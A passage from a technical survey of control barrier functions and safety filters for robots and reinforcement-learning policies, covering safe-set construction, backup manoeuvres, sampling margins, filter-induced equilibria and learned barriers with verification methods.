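| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 31% | 33% | 32% | 30% |
| 4 | 17% | 68% | 68% | 63% | 60% |
| 5 | 50% | 80% | 82% | 77% | 74% |

Braking limits probably do not explain every collision. Against a flat wall, k = 4 at 1 m/s requires at most 4 m/s² of braking, which the robot can deliver, yet it collided in 17% of trials. The zero collision rates do not prove safety either, as Kim points out. Against a wall, k = 2 at 5 m/s can require 10 m/s², twice the limit, and the 100 trials may never have reached such a state.

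### Whether the set or the function is at fault

Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt (2026), in *On the Degree of Safety*, distinguish two reasons a filter may have no solution, which helps an engineer decide what to change. Infeasibility is intrinsic if no controller can keep the system in the set, and representational if some controller can but the chosen h and α leave the filter without a solution. They recommend testing the set first, by checking whether each boundary point has a permitted input that keeps the system from leaving.

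Their example of a representational failure is ẋ = νx(1 − x²) + xu on the interval from −1 to 1, with constant ν > 0 and |u| ≤ ν/4. With h = 1 − x² and α(h) = νh/4, no permitted input satisfies the condition when |x| is between about 0.42 and 0.83. Raising the slope of α to ν/2 fixes this without changing the set or the permitted inputs. With a slope of 3ν/8, the condition still fails at some points for h = 1 − x², but it can be met throughout the interval if h is changed to 1 − x⁴.

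No such adjustment helps if the failure is intrinsic. Lin and colleagues simulated a vehicle with limited acceleration between two walls, using high-order CBFs based on position alone. When the program no longer had a solution, they raised the slopes from 4 to 8. This made it solvable again for a short time, but the vehicle still left the corridor. It also left the corridor when it braked fully from the start.

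They also propose a measure of how far a set is from being one the machine can stay in. It is the factor by which one would have to scale the permitted inputs to keep the system in the set from the worst boundary point. A drone with a top airspeed of 0.4 m/s in a wind of 0.5 m/s has a factor of 1.25 at the pillar, so it needs 25% more airspeed. For the vehicle and the set p ≥ 0, the factor is infinite, because a vehicle that touches the wall while moving into it crosses the boundary at once, however strong its brakes are.

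Freire and Nicotra extend the converse theorem of Ames and colleagues to systems with closed and bounded input sets. If the safe set is also closed and bounded and the same gradient condition holds, a suitable α exists whenever a controller can keep the system in the set, so the main task is to find such a set. When several constraints apply, a single input must satisfy all of them, and checking each one separately does not show that such an input exists.

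### Computing the safe set

For the vehicle, the remedy is to include the stopping distance, as Wolff and Buss did in 2005:

h = p − v²/2 when v < 0, and h = p otherwise.

While the vehicle approaches, ḣ = v(1 − u), so full braking gives ḣ = 0, which satisfies the condition for every α. Lin and colleagues use the same function to repair their corridor example. More complicated machines rarely have such a simple formula, so engineers have to compute h or an approximation.

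Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest possible safe set. For each state, it finds the lowest value that the original constraint function will reach if the controller keeps that minimum as high as possible. The system can stay safe from exactly those states where the result is nonnegative. For the vehicle, the best choice is full braking, which gives the stopping-distance function. The method handles input limits and nonlinear dynamics, but it usually needs a grid over all state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion.

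Sum-of-squares programming avoids the grid by searching for a polynomial h, as in Prajna and Jadbabaie's work on barrier certificates. If the system has a control input, the search must also find a controller. The unknown coefficients of h then multiply those of the controller, which makes the search non-convex. Algorithms typically improve either h or the controller while holding the other fixed, and they may miss a CBF that exists. Cohen and colleagues note that both this method and reachability scale poorly with the number of state variables. Sum-of-squares programming also usually requires polynomial dynamics, although *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) extends the approach to non-polynomial robot models.

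Wiltz, Tan and Dimarogonas (2023), in *Construction of Control Barrier Functions Using Predictions with Finite Horizon*, construct a new h from predictions over a limited time. They need a set of states known to be safe forever, and require each predicted path to reach it within that time. Among such paths, they choose the one whose lowest constraint function value is highest, and use that value as h.

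The example is a car with a minimum speed, which cannot stop but can drive in circles. If its smallest turning radius is r, it can stay safe forever from any position farther from the obstacle than 2r plus a small margin. For a turning radius of 5 m, a margin of 1 m and a top speed of 10 m/s, the formula gives a time limit of at most 2.7 seconds. The method requires solving an optimal-control problem for each state, and the proof assumes that the resulting h has no infinitely steep changes.

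### Backup manoeuvres

A backup CBF uses a manoeuvre that the engineer already trusts, such as braking to a stop. From the current state, the filter simulates the manoeuvre and sets h to the lowest safety margin along the way, including the margin at the end, where the system must reach a small set that it can stay in. The filter only restricts the policy's action so that the manoeuvre remains available, and the machine doesn't normally carry it out.

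If the vehicle's backup is full braking, this construction also gives p − v²/2. If the backup brakes at half strength, it gives p − v², and at 5 m/s the vehicle must stay 25 m away instead of 12.5 m. A poor backup therefore makes the filter more restrictive than necessary. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by computing a larger set from which a polynomial controller can return to the original backup set within the input limits.

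*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares backup CBFs with two methods that switch between the policy and the backup. One, model predictive shielding, checks whether the backup would still work after one more step of the policy. The other, gatekeeper, searches for the longest time the policy can run before the backup has to take over.

They tested all three on a simulated robot in a narrow hallway, where a faster obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly passed through. The backup maneuver was to retreat into a side pocket. The backup CBF left the policy's action unchanged in 28.8% of steps and model predictive shielding in 55.3%, but neither got the robot to its goal. Gatekeeper left the action unchanged in 87.5% of steps and reached the goal. The backup CBF took about 10 ms per decision, while shielding and a parallel version of gatekeeper each took 1.3 ms.

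These averages come from five trials, and Panagou, one of the four authors, helped develop gatekeeper. Still, a plausible reason for the difference is that a backup CBF keeps the retreat available at every moment, even if continuing with the policy for a few seconds would lead to a state from which retreat is easier.

### Simpler models and smaller sets

Another approach is to find a CBF for a simplified model and transfer it to the real machine. For a robot arm or a drone, the simplified model might treat velocity as the input. Its CBF gives a safe velocity, and a second controller makes the machine follow that velocity. Cohen and colleagues explain that a Lyapunov function for the tracking error can complete the safety proof. The approach scales to complicated machines because it avoids searching their whole state space, but the guarantee depends on how well the machine follows the simplified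 model.

Cohen, Cosner and Ames build the tracking error into h. For a position p with constraint function ψ₀(p) and safe velocity k(p), their function is

h = ψ₀(p) − (v − k(p))²/(2μ),

where μ is a positive constant. For the vehicle, ψ₀ = p. If the safe velocity is close to zero, h is roughly p − v²/(2μ), which is the stopping-distance function with μ as the deceleration. Their theory assumes unlimited inputs, so an engineer has to make sure separately that μ is no more than 1 m/s².

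The construction also requires the input to affect the constrained quantity. For a cart with a hanging pendulum, the construction works everywhere for limits on the cart's position, but it fails for limits on the pendulum's angle when the pendulum is horizontal, because pushing the cart then has no immediate effect on the angle. Cohen, Cosner and Ames also tested their method on a real quadrotor.

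*Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, 2023) describes input-constrained CBFs as a generalisation of high-order CBFs. They include the input limits from the start. Their construction uses the same kind of chain of functions, but wherever the input appears, it substitutes the permitted input with the worst effect. This trims the set until some permitted input can keep the system in what remains. For the vehicle, one more function and slopes of 0.4 are enough for speeds up to 5 m/s. But the trimmed set excludes even a vehicle parked within 6.25 m of the wall, so the method can be very conservative.

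Freire and Nicotra add a movable target to the state instead. A stabilising controller steers the system towards the target, and a "dynamic safety margin" measures how close the resulting path would come to breaking a constraint. The filter can change both the input and the target. The method handles input limits and any relative degree, and its optimisation program always has a solution. However, it needs an existing stabilising controller. In their simulations, backup CBFs sometimes performed better but were harder to implement with several constraints.

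### Between two decisions

The theorem assumes that the controller reacts continuously, but a computer picks an input and holds it until the next decision. Suppose a drone must stay within 10 m of its base, so h = 100 − d², where d is its distance from the base. The drone is on the boundary and flies along the tangent at 5 m/s. Then ḣ = 0 and the filter accepts the action. If the next decision comes 0.1 seconds later, the drone is already 1.2 cm outside the boundary.

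Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, add a margin to prevent this. Let T be the time between decisions and η the fastest rate at which ḣ can fall during that time. In the sign convention used here, their condition at each decision is

ḣ ≥ −γh/T + ηT/2, with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

At a time τ after the decision, h is at least its starting value plus τḣ − ητ²/2. Putting in the condition gives

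h(τ) ≥ (1 − γτ/T)h(0) + ητ(T − τ)/2,

which stays nonnegative until the next decision. For the drone, η = 50, so ḣ must be at least 2.5 on the boundary. The drone therefore has to fly inwards at 0.125 m/s or more, which brings it back exactly to the boundary after 0.1 seconds.

The margin makes the usable set smaller. With γ = 1, the drone is not allowed to move outwards once it is within about 1.2 cm of the boundary. Making decisions twice as often cuts this distance to a quarter. Breeden and colleagues prove that their margin is at most half as large as one based on a bound on how much the original condition can change between decisions.

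In *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025) apply the same correction to the last function in a high-order chain. In simulations, their method kept a wheeled robot safe in cases where ordinary high-order CBFs failed. They warn that margins for several constraints can conflict.

An engineer can also do without a margin and accept small violations. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) shows that, under suitable assumptions, fast enough sampling keeps the system in a set slightly larger than the safe set. *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) notes that discrete-time CBFs enforce safety only at the moments of decision, so its crane controller uses a version that also covers the time between them.

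Even a computer-checked certificate needs a margin to account for the time between a real controller's decisions. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* produces a barrier that is valid in continuous time, then adds this margin. The designer has to choose how fast the filter lets h fall. The certificate sets a lower limit on this rate, and the time between decisions sets an upper limit.

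### Disturbances and estimated states

For a disturbance that changes ẋ by at most D, Garg and colleagues require

L_f h + L_g h u ≥ −α(h) + lD,

where l is the steepest slope of h. The extra term covers the worst direction of the disturbance. If the controller knows the state only to within an error ε, they also keep the estimated state where h ≥ lε, so that h is nonnegative at the true state.

These margins depend on the choice of h. The drone's function h = d² − 1 gets steeper with distance, so its slope has no upper limit on an unbounded area. With h = d − 1, which describes the same safe set, the slope is 1 everywhere. An unmodelled gust of up to 0.3 m/s then adds 0.3 to the right-hand side, and a position error of 0.2 m means the drone's estimated distance from the pillar's centre must be at least 1.2 m.

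The vehicle's stopping-distance function has no margin, because even full braking only keeps h constant. The designer therefore has to allow for weaker brakes and larger errors. At a measured speed of 5 m/s towards the wall, the distance the vehicle needs grows as follows.

| What the designer allows for | Distance needed (m) |
|---|---|
| Exact model, exact measurements, continuous control | 12.5 |
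| Brakes that may deliver only 0.8 m/s² | 15.6 |
| Also errors of 0.2 m/s in speed and 0.5 m in position | 17.4 |
| Also 0.1 s between decisions, with full acceleration towards the wall in between | 18.6 |

Without these margins, the vehicle cannot correct an error the way the drone can after a gust. If its distance to the line is 0.3 m less than its stopping distance, full braking brings it to rest 0.3 m beyond the line, and no later action can reduce that overshoot.

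## Filtering policies trained by reinforcement learning, 2018 to 2026

The condition ḣ ≥ −α(h) concerns the action the machine carries out, however the controller chose it. The safety proof therefore applies to a neural network as well as to a hand-written controller, even before the network has learned anything. A policy in training keeps changing and picks some actions at random to explore, but if a working filter checks every action, the machine stays in its safe set throughout training.

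A policy that adds random noise to its actions violates the safety theorem's assumption that the controller's output has no jumps. In practice, the sampled-data conditions of the previous section apply instead, and Yun and colleagues state their guarantee in sampled-data form.

An engineer can add the filter after training a policy or train the policy with the filter in place. The machine is equally safe either way while the filter is running, but the choice affects how many accidents happen during training, what the policy learns, and how well the filtered machine performs its task.

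### Where to put the filter

Two early papers added filters to policies that were still learning. Dalal and colleagues (2018) made the action correction the last layer of the policy network. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) used control barrier functions, which also guided learning by limiting which policies the agent could try.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training with a filter. In the first, the filter is part of the environment. The learning algorithm is unchanged, and it receives the outcome of each action without being told whether the filter altered what the policy proposed. In the second, the filter is part of the policy, as in Dalal's design, and the algorithm differentiates through it. This gives the algorithm more direct information about the filter but needs more computation.

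Many of these algorithms train two networks, an actor that proposes actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow from a given action in a given state. Training shifts the actor's proposals in the direction that increases the critic's estimate.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return, the total reward over time, is the same for both arrangements. The training updates are also identical for algorithms with a random policy and a critic that rates only states. The arrangements differ when the policy is deterministic and the critic rates actions.

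### Many proposals, one action

The robot in the filter example controls its velocity directly and is at (2, 0), 1 m from a round obstacle. With α(h) = h, the filter limits its approach speed to 0.75 m/s, so the proposals (−1, 1), (−2, 1) and (−20, 1) all become (−0.75, 1). Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. All unsafe proposals on the same line perpendicular to the boundary of the acceptable actions become the same action. Where that boundary has a corner, a wedge of proposals does too.

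If the filter is part of the environment, the three proposals have identical consequences, so an accurate critic gives them the same value. Its estimate does not vary with the first component, so the actor gets no signal to change that component.

If the filter is part of the policy, the critic evaluates only the actions the machine carries out, so its estimate need not be flat. But the signal to the actor must pass back through the filter. Near the proposal (−2, 1), the filter turns any (v₁, v₂) into (−0.75, v₂), so the derivative of its output with respect to v₁ is zero, and the first component of the signal becomes zero too.

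Suppose the best action in this state is (0, 1), which takes the robot past the obstacle without approaching it. A policy that proposes (−2, 1) cannot learn this from small changes to v₁, because they have no effect. It may still improve through experience in other states, since the same network handles every state.

Markgraf and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated quadrotor in one fixed state. They trained a critic for that state and then updated a single proposed action 50 times. Without a filter, the proposal reached the best action, which was also safe. With a filter in either position, neither the proposal nor the filter's corrected action reached it. This is close to a worst case, because the policy could not learn from any other state.

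In the full experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy. This is probably because a critic is never perfectly accurate in practice, so its estimate is rarely completely flat, whereas the filter's derivative in the blocked direction is always zero. With suitable remedies, however, training with the filter in the policy matched or beat the alternative across a range of environments.

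### Penalising corrections

The usual remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes:

w‖proposed action − applied action‖².

For the proposal (−2, 1), the correction is 1.25 m/s, so the penalty is about 1.56w. The penalty shrinks as the proposal gets closer to an acceptable one, which gives the actor a direction to improve in.

The penalty for corrections differs from the penalties for breaking rules discussed at the start, because a policy can avoid it without changing the machine's behaviour, by proposing the action that the filter would have applied. In principle, the penalty therefore does not lower the best achievable return. But a policy that explores at random will sometimes need correcting near a limit, so a heavy penalty may keep it further from the limit than necessary.

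When the filter is part of the policy, adding a penalty to the reward does not help, because the penalty signal still has to pass through the filter to reach the actor. Markgraf and colleagues therefore train a second critic that predicts future penalties from the actor's original proposals, so the penalty signal bypasses the filter.

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, found that aliasing can stop learning altogether. Their filter uses a learned Koopman model, which computes a list of features longer than the state itself and uses a linear model to predict how they will change. They made the filter part of the environment and trained policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm. One test system was a cart that has to balance a pole while both stay within limits.

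Four of ten cart-pole runs never learned the task. Their final returns were between 8 and 32, compared with about 136 for the others. In one of the failed runs, the filter mapped 55% of the range of possible actions to a single action, and the critic's estimate varied by less than 0.001 over the whole range. In a run that learned the task, the estimate varied by 1.14.

With a correction penalty of weight 0.3, all four runs recovered, reaching returns between 134 and 137 without violations. The penalty did not affect the healthy runs. With a weight of 1, one run recovered only partially, so the weight still matters. Kushwaha and Biron chose 0.3 on the cart-pole tasks and then used it throughout.

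They also tried training the critic on the applied actions instead of the proposed ones. The actor's updates then relied on the critic's estimates for proposed actions unlike any in the critic's training data. With this change, one of ten cart-pole runs still stalled despite the penalty.

### Whether filtering lowers the best achievable return

Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a perfect filter does not lower the best return that a safe policy can achieve. Such a filter changes an action only if the action could take the system out of the largest set in which it can stay safe.

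The proof starts from a policy that never leaves this set. Such a policy needs no corrections, so it earns the same return with or without the filter. The best filtered return is therefore at least as high as the best safe return. It also cannot be higher, because any policy combined with the filter is itself a safe policy.

A CBF filter is usually not perfect in this sense. Suppose the robot 1 m from the obstacle makes ten decisions a second and can change its velocity instantly. A perfect filter would allow it to approach at up to 10 m/s, because it would reach the surface just as it made its next decision and could stop there. The CBF condition with α(h) = h allows only 0.75 m/s.

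By the same argument, the best policy under a CBF filter is the best of all policies that never need correcting, so the filter lowers the achievable return only if every optimal safe policy uses actions that the filter rejects. Yun and colleagues prove a similar result for their filter. To improve the return, a designer should therefore look for a larger safe set or a less restrictive α.

The theorem of Oh and colleagues also covers learning. An algorithm that converges on every standard reinforcement learning problem also converges on a filtered one, because a filtered problem is itself a standard problem. This gives little practical assurance, because algorithms that use neural networks generally lack this guarantee. Training on a filtered problem can go badly, as it did in the stalled cart-pole runs.

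Oh and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of test problems. The car had to reach a goal among four pillars in one task and drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall in the other. They compared two filters with plain SAC and with constrained policy optimisation, which limits the expected amount of rule-breaking. They trained each method five times per task.

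One filter simulated a fallback manoeuvre before allowing each action to check that the car could stop safely. It prevented every violation in training, and the final returns matched or exceeded those of the other methods. The second filter used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than either method without a filter.

These results support the theorem, although neither filter used a CBF. Plain SAC was also penalized for violations, because the first one ended the episode and the car lost all later reward. The comparison therefore does not show how much reward a policy could get by violating the safety constraints.

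### Training with the filter or adding it later

Yun and colleagues compare the two options directly in a drone experiment. Their filter is a backup CBF, and they first train its recovery policy by reinforcement learning. If the policy stays in the safe set and reaches a small region known to be safe after N steps, its reward is β^N, with β below 1, so faster recoveries receive more reward. Otherwise, the reward is zero. They then train the task policy with the filter as its last layer.

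The drone had to follow a vertical loop that peaked at 3.5 m while staying below a 3 m ceiling. A policy trained with the filter in place stayed below the ceiling in every test episode. A policy given the same filter only after training was equally safe, but its tracking errors were 41% to 45% larger because its training gave no incentive to fly well under the ceiling.

The quality of the filter mattered even more. Replacing the learned recovery manoeuvre with one from a formula raised the typical position error from 0.59 m to 1.34 m. With a filter based on a high-order CBF, the error was 3.71 m, even though that policy was also trained with its filter in place. The high-order condition could correct only the thrust, because the drone's rotation affects its height less directly. All these policies were completely safe in the tests, so safety results alone would not have distinguished them.

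Other results also favour training with the filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues (2025), as reported by Kushwaha and Biron, found that filtering during training, together with a penalty on corrections, improved the return and the speed of learning on simulated and real quadrotors. Kushwaha and Biron's own filter also reduced violations during training. When a simulated quadrotor followed a path in a vertical plane, their filter resulted in 5.7 violations per 1,000 training steps, compared with 13.8 for a method that penalised violations.

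The disadvantage of training with the filter is that the policy may come to rely on it. When Yun and colleagues removed the filter after training, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to zero. Penalizing the filter's corrections during training reduces this reliance but does not always remove it. Kushwaha and Biron trained policies with this penalty and then switched the filter off. Their quadrotor policies were unsafe in at most 2.1% of episodes on average per task, but their cart-pole policies were unsafe in 15% to 30% of episodes, and their policies for a simulated running robot in 84%. An engineer therefore cannot assume that the filter can be safely removed after training.

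### What the Koopman filter protected

Kushwaha and Biron ran their comparison on ten simulated tasks, training each method five times on each task. Six tasks involved a cart-pole or a quadrotor that had to hold a position or follow a path. Two involved walking or running robots with a speed limit, and two a robot that had to stay within a marked area. The baselines were plain SAC, another standard algorithm (PPO), SAC with a fixed penalty for violations, and SAC with a Lagrange multiplier, which adjusts the penalty automatically to keep violations below 1% of steps.

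On the six cart-pole and quadrotor tasks, SAC with the filter never broke a limit that the filter protected. The two penalty-based methods broke these limits in at most 1% of quadrotor episodes and 1.2% to 9.6% of cart-pole episodes. Plain SAC broke them in up to 58% of episodes, and PPO in up to 74%.

However, the filter enforced only the limits for which it had a barrier function. On the two tasks with a quadrotor flying in three dimensions, the filtered policies broke other limits, such as those on velocity, in 6.3% and 12.6% of steps. Plain SAC broke them about as often, while the penalty-based methods broke no limits.

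This also affects the paper's claim of higher returns on these two tasks. The filtered policies scored 223 and 213, compared with 218 and 204 for the Lagrange method. But when Kushwaha and Biron combined the filter with a Lagrange multiplier that covered every limit, the violations disappeared and the returns fell to 219 and 204. The filtered policies' higher returns therefore probably came from breaking the unprotected limits. The combination was more useful on the cart-pole, where it removed the violations that remained under the Lagrange method alone.

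The filter also failed in some situations it was meant to handle. In one navigation task, a robot had to turn before it could push itself away from a wall, but the filter checked only one step ahead. The filter had to relax its conditions in 10.6% of steps, and 26% of episodes were unsafe, compared with 16% for the Lagrange method.

A quadrotor that was 5% heavier than expected also fell below its minimum height in every three-dimensional episode. The same happened when the filter used the simulator's physical model for the expected weight, so errors in the learned model did not cause this. The extra weight used half of the thrust available for corrections.

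### Testing filtered policies after training

Because the learned model is approximate, the barrier condition does not guarantee safety, so Kushwaha and Biron test the finished policy and filter together. The filter has an adjustable margin that makes its condition stricter to allow for model error. They fix a sequence of margins in advance, from large to small, and run 300 new episodes with each. A margin passes if at most eight episodes are unsafe. They stop testing at the first failure and use the last margin that passed.

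If a policy's true risk is above 5% per episode, this procedure approves it with probability at most 5%. This bound holds even if the model is inaccurate, but only for the tested policy under the tested conditions. It is also a much weaker guarantee than forward invariance.

The method also works for policies that trained without a filter. Kushwaha and Biron tested 120 such policies, trained on eight tasks with plain SAC and the two penalty-based versions. Without the filter, 78 passed a single test, and 114 passed at some margin once the filter was added.

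| Training method | Tasks | Passed as trained | Passed with filter | Return without filter | Return with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAC | Cart-pole | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 138 | 133 |
| Plain SAC | Quadrotor | 12 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 219 | 219 |
| Plain SAC | Walking and running | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7,267 | 543 |
| Fixed penalty | Cart-pole | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 134 | 134 |
| Fixed penalty | Quadrotor | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 208 | 208 |
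| Fixed penalty | Walking and running | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2,720 | 2,337 |
| Lagrange multiplier | Cart-pole | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 134 | 133 |
| Lagrange multiplier | Quadrotor | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 215 | 214 |
| Lagrange multiplier | Walking and running | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2,760 | 1,335 |

The returns are averages over the policies that passed with the filter. Most of the 36 additional passes came from plain SAC on the cart-pole and on the walking and running tasks. The filter lowered the return only slightly on the cart-pole, but by more than 90% on the walking and running tasks, where plain SAC had learned to ignore the speed limit.

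Adding the filter after training barely reduced performance on the cart-pole and quadrotor tasks, unlike in the drone experiment of Yun and colleagues, probably because the tasks differed. The loop that Yun and colleagues' drone followed passed through the ceiling, so the filter had to intervene on every circuit. Kushwaha and Biron's quadrotors were close to a protected limit in at most 3% of steps, so the filter had little to correct. In the walking and running tasks, the robots were close to the speed limit in 69% and 99% of steps.

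Training with the filter did not help much on those two tasks either. The policies that trained with it also passed the test, but only with larger margins, and their return then averaged about 1,100, compared with 2,337 for policies that trained with a fixed penalty and got the filter afterwards. When a policy has to work near a limit and the filter's model is poor, it can therefore be better to teach the policy to respect the limit and use the filter as a backup.

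### How a filter can stop a machine short of its goal

A filter can also prevent a policy from finishing its task. By the ring argument, this must happen from some starting points around an obstacle if the filtered controller is continuous, even if the policy alone would always reach the goal.

Tan and Dimarogonas (2024) give an example in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*. The system ẋ = −x + u moves to the origin by itself, so the nominal policy can propose u = 0. The obstacle is a disc of radius 2 centred at (0, 4), and h is the squared distance to its centre minus 4.

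At (0, 6), directly behind the obstacle, h is zero and the system would move with velocity (0, −6), straight into the disc. The gradient of h is (0, 4), so ḣ would be −24, but it must be at least zero. The filter therefore adds

(24/16) × (0, 4) = (0, 6),

which cancels the motion exactly. The system stays at (0, 6) forever, although it would have reached the origin without the filter.

New resting points of this kind can occur only on the boundary of the safe set. At any resting point, ḣ is zero. Inside the set, α(h) is positive, so the condition holds there as a strict inequality. The filter then leaves the policy's action unchanged, so the machine would rest there without the filter too. Outside the set, the condition requires h to rise, so the machine cannot rest there.

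The quadratic program of 2014, which relaxes the goal condition, can also create resting points inside the safe set. Tan and Dimarogonas show that a higher weight p on progress can move these points closer to the goal, but the resting point at (0, 6) exists for every value of p.

This resting point is harmless in practice because it is unstable. If the system is slightly to one side, it slides around the disc and reaches the origin. But Reis and colleagues (2021) showed that a filter of this type can also create stable resting points, even for a machine that controls its velocity directly and faces a single round obstacle.

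A small change to the example shows how. Let the robot control its velocity, and let the policy propose (−k₁x₁, −k₂x₂). With k₁ = k₂ = 1, the motion is the same as before. On the edge of the disc, the filter removes the part of the velocity that points into the obstacle and leaves the part along the edge. At an angle θ from the top of the disc, that part is

sin θ × (4k₂ + 2(k₂ − k₁) cos θ),

where a positive value means that the robot moves away from the top. With equal gains this is 4 sin θ, so the robot slides around. With k₁ = 4 and k₂ = 1, it is sin θ × (4 − 6 cos θ), which is negative for angles up to about 48°. A robot on that part of the edge slides back to the top and stays there.

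The second policy corrects sideways errors so strongly that it keeps pulling the robot back behind the obstacle. The trap appears whenever k₁ is more than three times k₂. Both policies reach the goal from every starting point without an obstacle, so tests without the filter would not reveal the difference.

### Runaway paths and cycles

A filter can also send a system off to infinity. Take

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂, ẋ₂ = u,

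with the policy u = −4x₁ − 3x₂, which brings the system to the origin from everywhere. Suppose that x₂ must stay at −1 or above, so h = x₂ + 1. If the system starts at x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 0, the policy needs to push x₂ far below −1 to bring x₁ back. The filter prevents this, so ẋ₁ is always at least x₁ − 1, and x₁ grows exponentially. The system satisfies h ≥ 0 the whole time.

No other safe controller could have brought the system back from this initial state, so the problem is in the constraint, not in how the filter computes its corrections. A designer who tests the policy and the constraint separately would miss it.

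Filtered systems can also cycle forever instead of settling, according to earlier work cited by Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*. Oh and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a policy that does not account for the filter keeps proposing unsafe actions and the filter keeps overriding them, so the machine moves back and forth.

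### Optimising the policy and the filter together

For linear systems with a linear policy u = −Kx, Chen and colleagues try to remove unwanted resting points by adjusting the policy and the filter together. Their method changes K, the slope of α, and the weights used to measure the size of a change to the action, but keeps the function h fixed. In the example above, lowering k₁ relative to k₂ could avoid the trap.

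The method simulates the filtered system from many random starting points and measures the squared distance to the goal, at the end and along the way. It then changes the parameters to reduce the average. A path that ends in a trap stays far from the goal and raises the average, so the optimisation favours parameters that free it. An additional constraint ensures that, throughout training, the policy would reach the goal without the filter.

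They tested the method on a point in the plane that controls its velocity directly:

- When the safe set was a disc, the initial filter created two unwanted resting points on the boundary, one of them stable. After training, neither remained.
- With a single round obstacle, there was one stable resting point at first. After training, every simulated path reached the goal. An unstable resting point appeared to remain, which no linear policy with a filter can avoid.
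- With five elliptical obstacles in a rectangular area, there were three stable resting points and one unstable one. After training, only unstable ones were left.

The paths stayed in the safe set in all three cases. The improvement depends on simulated paths, so the method could miss a small trap that no sampled path entered. The method also relies on a stability test that works only for linear systems with linear policies. Applying the method to a neural network would require another way to ensure that the policy itself still reaches the goal.

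## Learned barrier functions, learned models and large pretrained agents

For most of the filters described so far, an engineer wrote down h and a model of the machine. Writing these is difficult when the machine has many state variables, and harder when the danger is a spilled bag or a toxic sentence, for which nobody has a formula. Researchers therefore learn h, the model or both from data, and some now put barrier filters on large pretrained models. The safety theorem has the same hypotheses in all these cases, but they are harder to check.

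### Training a network to serve as h

Training starts from sample states that someone has labelled safe or unsafe. It adds up three kinds of error and adjusts the network to reduce the total. Writing [z]₊ for the larger of z and zero, and ε for a small margin, the errors are

- [ε − h(x)]₊ at each safe state
- [h(x) + ε]₊ at each unsafe state
- [ε − r(x)]₊ at each state where the barrier condition should hold.

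Here r(x) is the highest value of ḣ + α(h) that a permitted input can achieve. If each input has its own limits, the best choice is to set it to whichever limit raises h faster, so r is easy to compute. For the vehicle in front of the wall, whose acceleration is at most 1 m/s²,

r = v ∂h/∂p + |∂h/∂v| + α(h).

The first two errors alone would train an ordinary classifier. The third connects h to what the machine can do.

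The labels must also be consistent with the machine's limits. Suppose someone labels every state in front of the wall as safe, including the one 10 m away at 5 m/s, from which a crash is certain. No valid CBF can be nonnegative at that state and negative behind the wall. A flexible network may still reduce all three errors to zero on a finite sample, because the condition can fail between the sampled states.

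*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a learned barrier for a robot arm handling a bag that spills when lifted. The state is a latent vector, a list of numbers that a network computes from the robot's observations. The action has seven components for the gripper's movement, rotation and opening. Without a filter, the arm always lifted the bag and spilled it. A filter that switched to a safe action near the boundary barely let the arm move the bag, while the learned barrier let it slide the bag along the table. The learned barrier needed training data that included actions from the policy the filter would later correct.

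### What verification adds and what it costs

A low training error shows that the condition holds, or nearly holds, at the sampled states, but the theorem requires it to hold at every state in the set. There are three common ways to establish the condition on the whole set.

One method is to sample densely and bound how much r can change between samples. Suppose r is at least 0.1 at every sample and has a Lipschitz constant of 5, meaning it changes by at most 5 per unit of distance, where distance is the largest difference in any one variable. Then r cannot become negative within 0.02 of a sample. If each variable ranges over an interval of length 1, covering the region takes 25 evenly spaced points per variable, which is 625 points for two variables, 244 million for six and about 10¹⁴ for ten.

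The Lipschitz constant of r must be a proven bound, because an estimate from the same samples could miss a place where r changes faster. Since r contains the slope of h, the bound must also limit how fast that slope changes. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output the larger of their input and zero. The slope of a ReLU jumps at zero, so when h is such a network, r generally has no Lipschitz constant, and h fails the theorem's requirement that it be continuously differentiable.

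Bound propagation computes lower and upper bounds for a whole box of states at once, layer by layer for each unit in the network and then for r. If the lower bound on r is at least zero, the condition holds throughout the box. The bounds can be loose because the calculation doesn't fully track how quantities depend on each other. For x between 0 and 1, for example, simple interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. If the result is inconclusive, the program splits the box and repeats the calculation on each part, and the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

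A satisfiability solver searches for a counterexample, a state with h ≥ 0 and r < 0. If it proves that none exists, the condition holds throughout the region. If it finds one, the engineer can add it to the training data and retrain the network. Each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with 100 of them has up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, on/off patterns. Solvers can exclude many patterns at once, but the worst-case solving time still grows exponentially with the size of the network.

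All three methods prove something about the model in the computer, so errors in that model still need a separate margin.

### Learning the recovery manoeuvre instead

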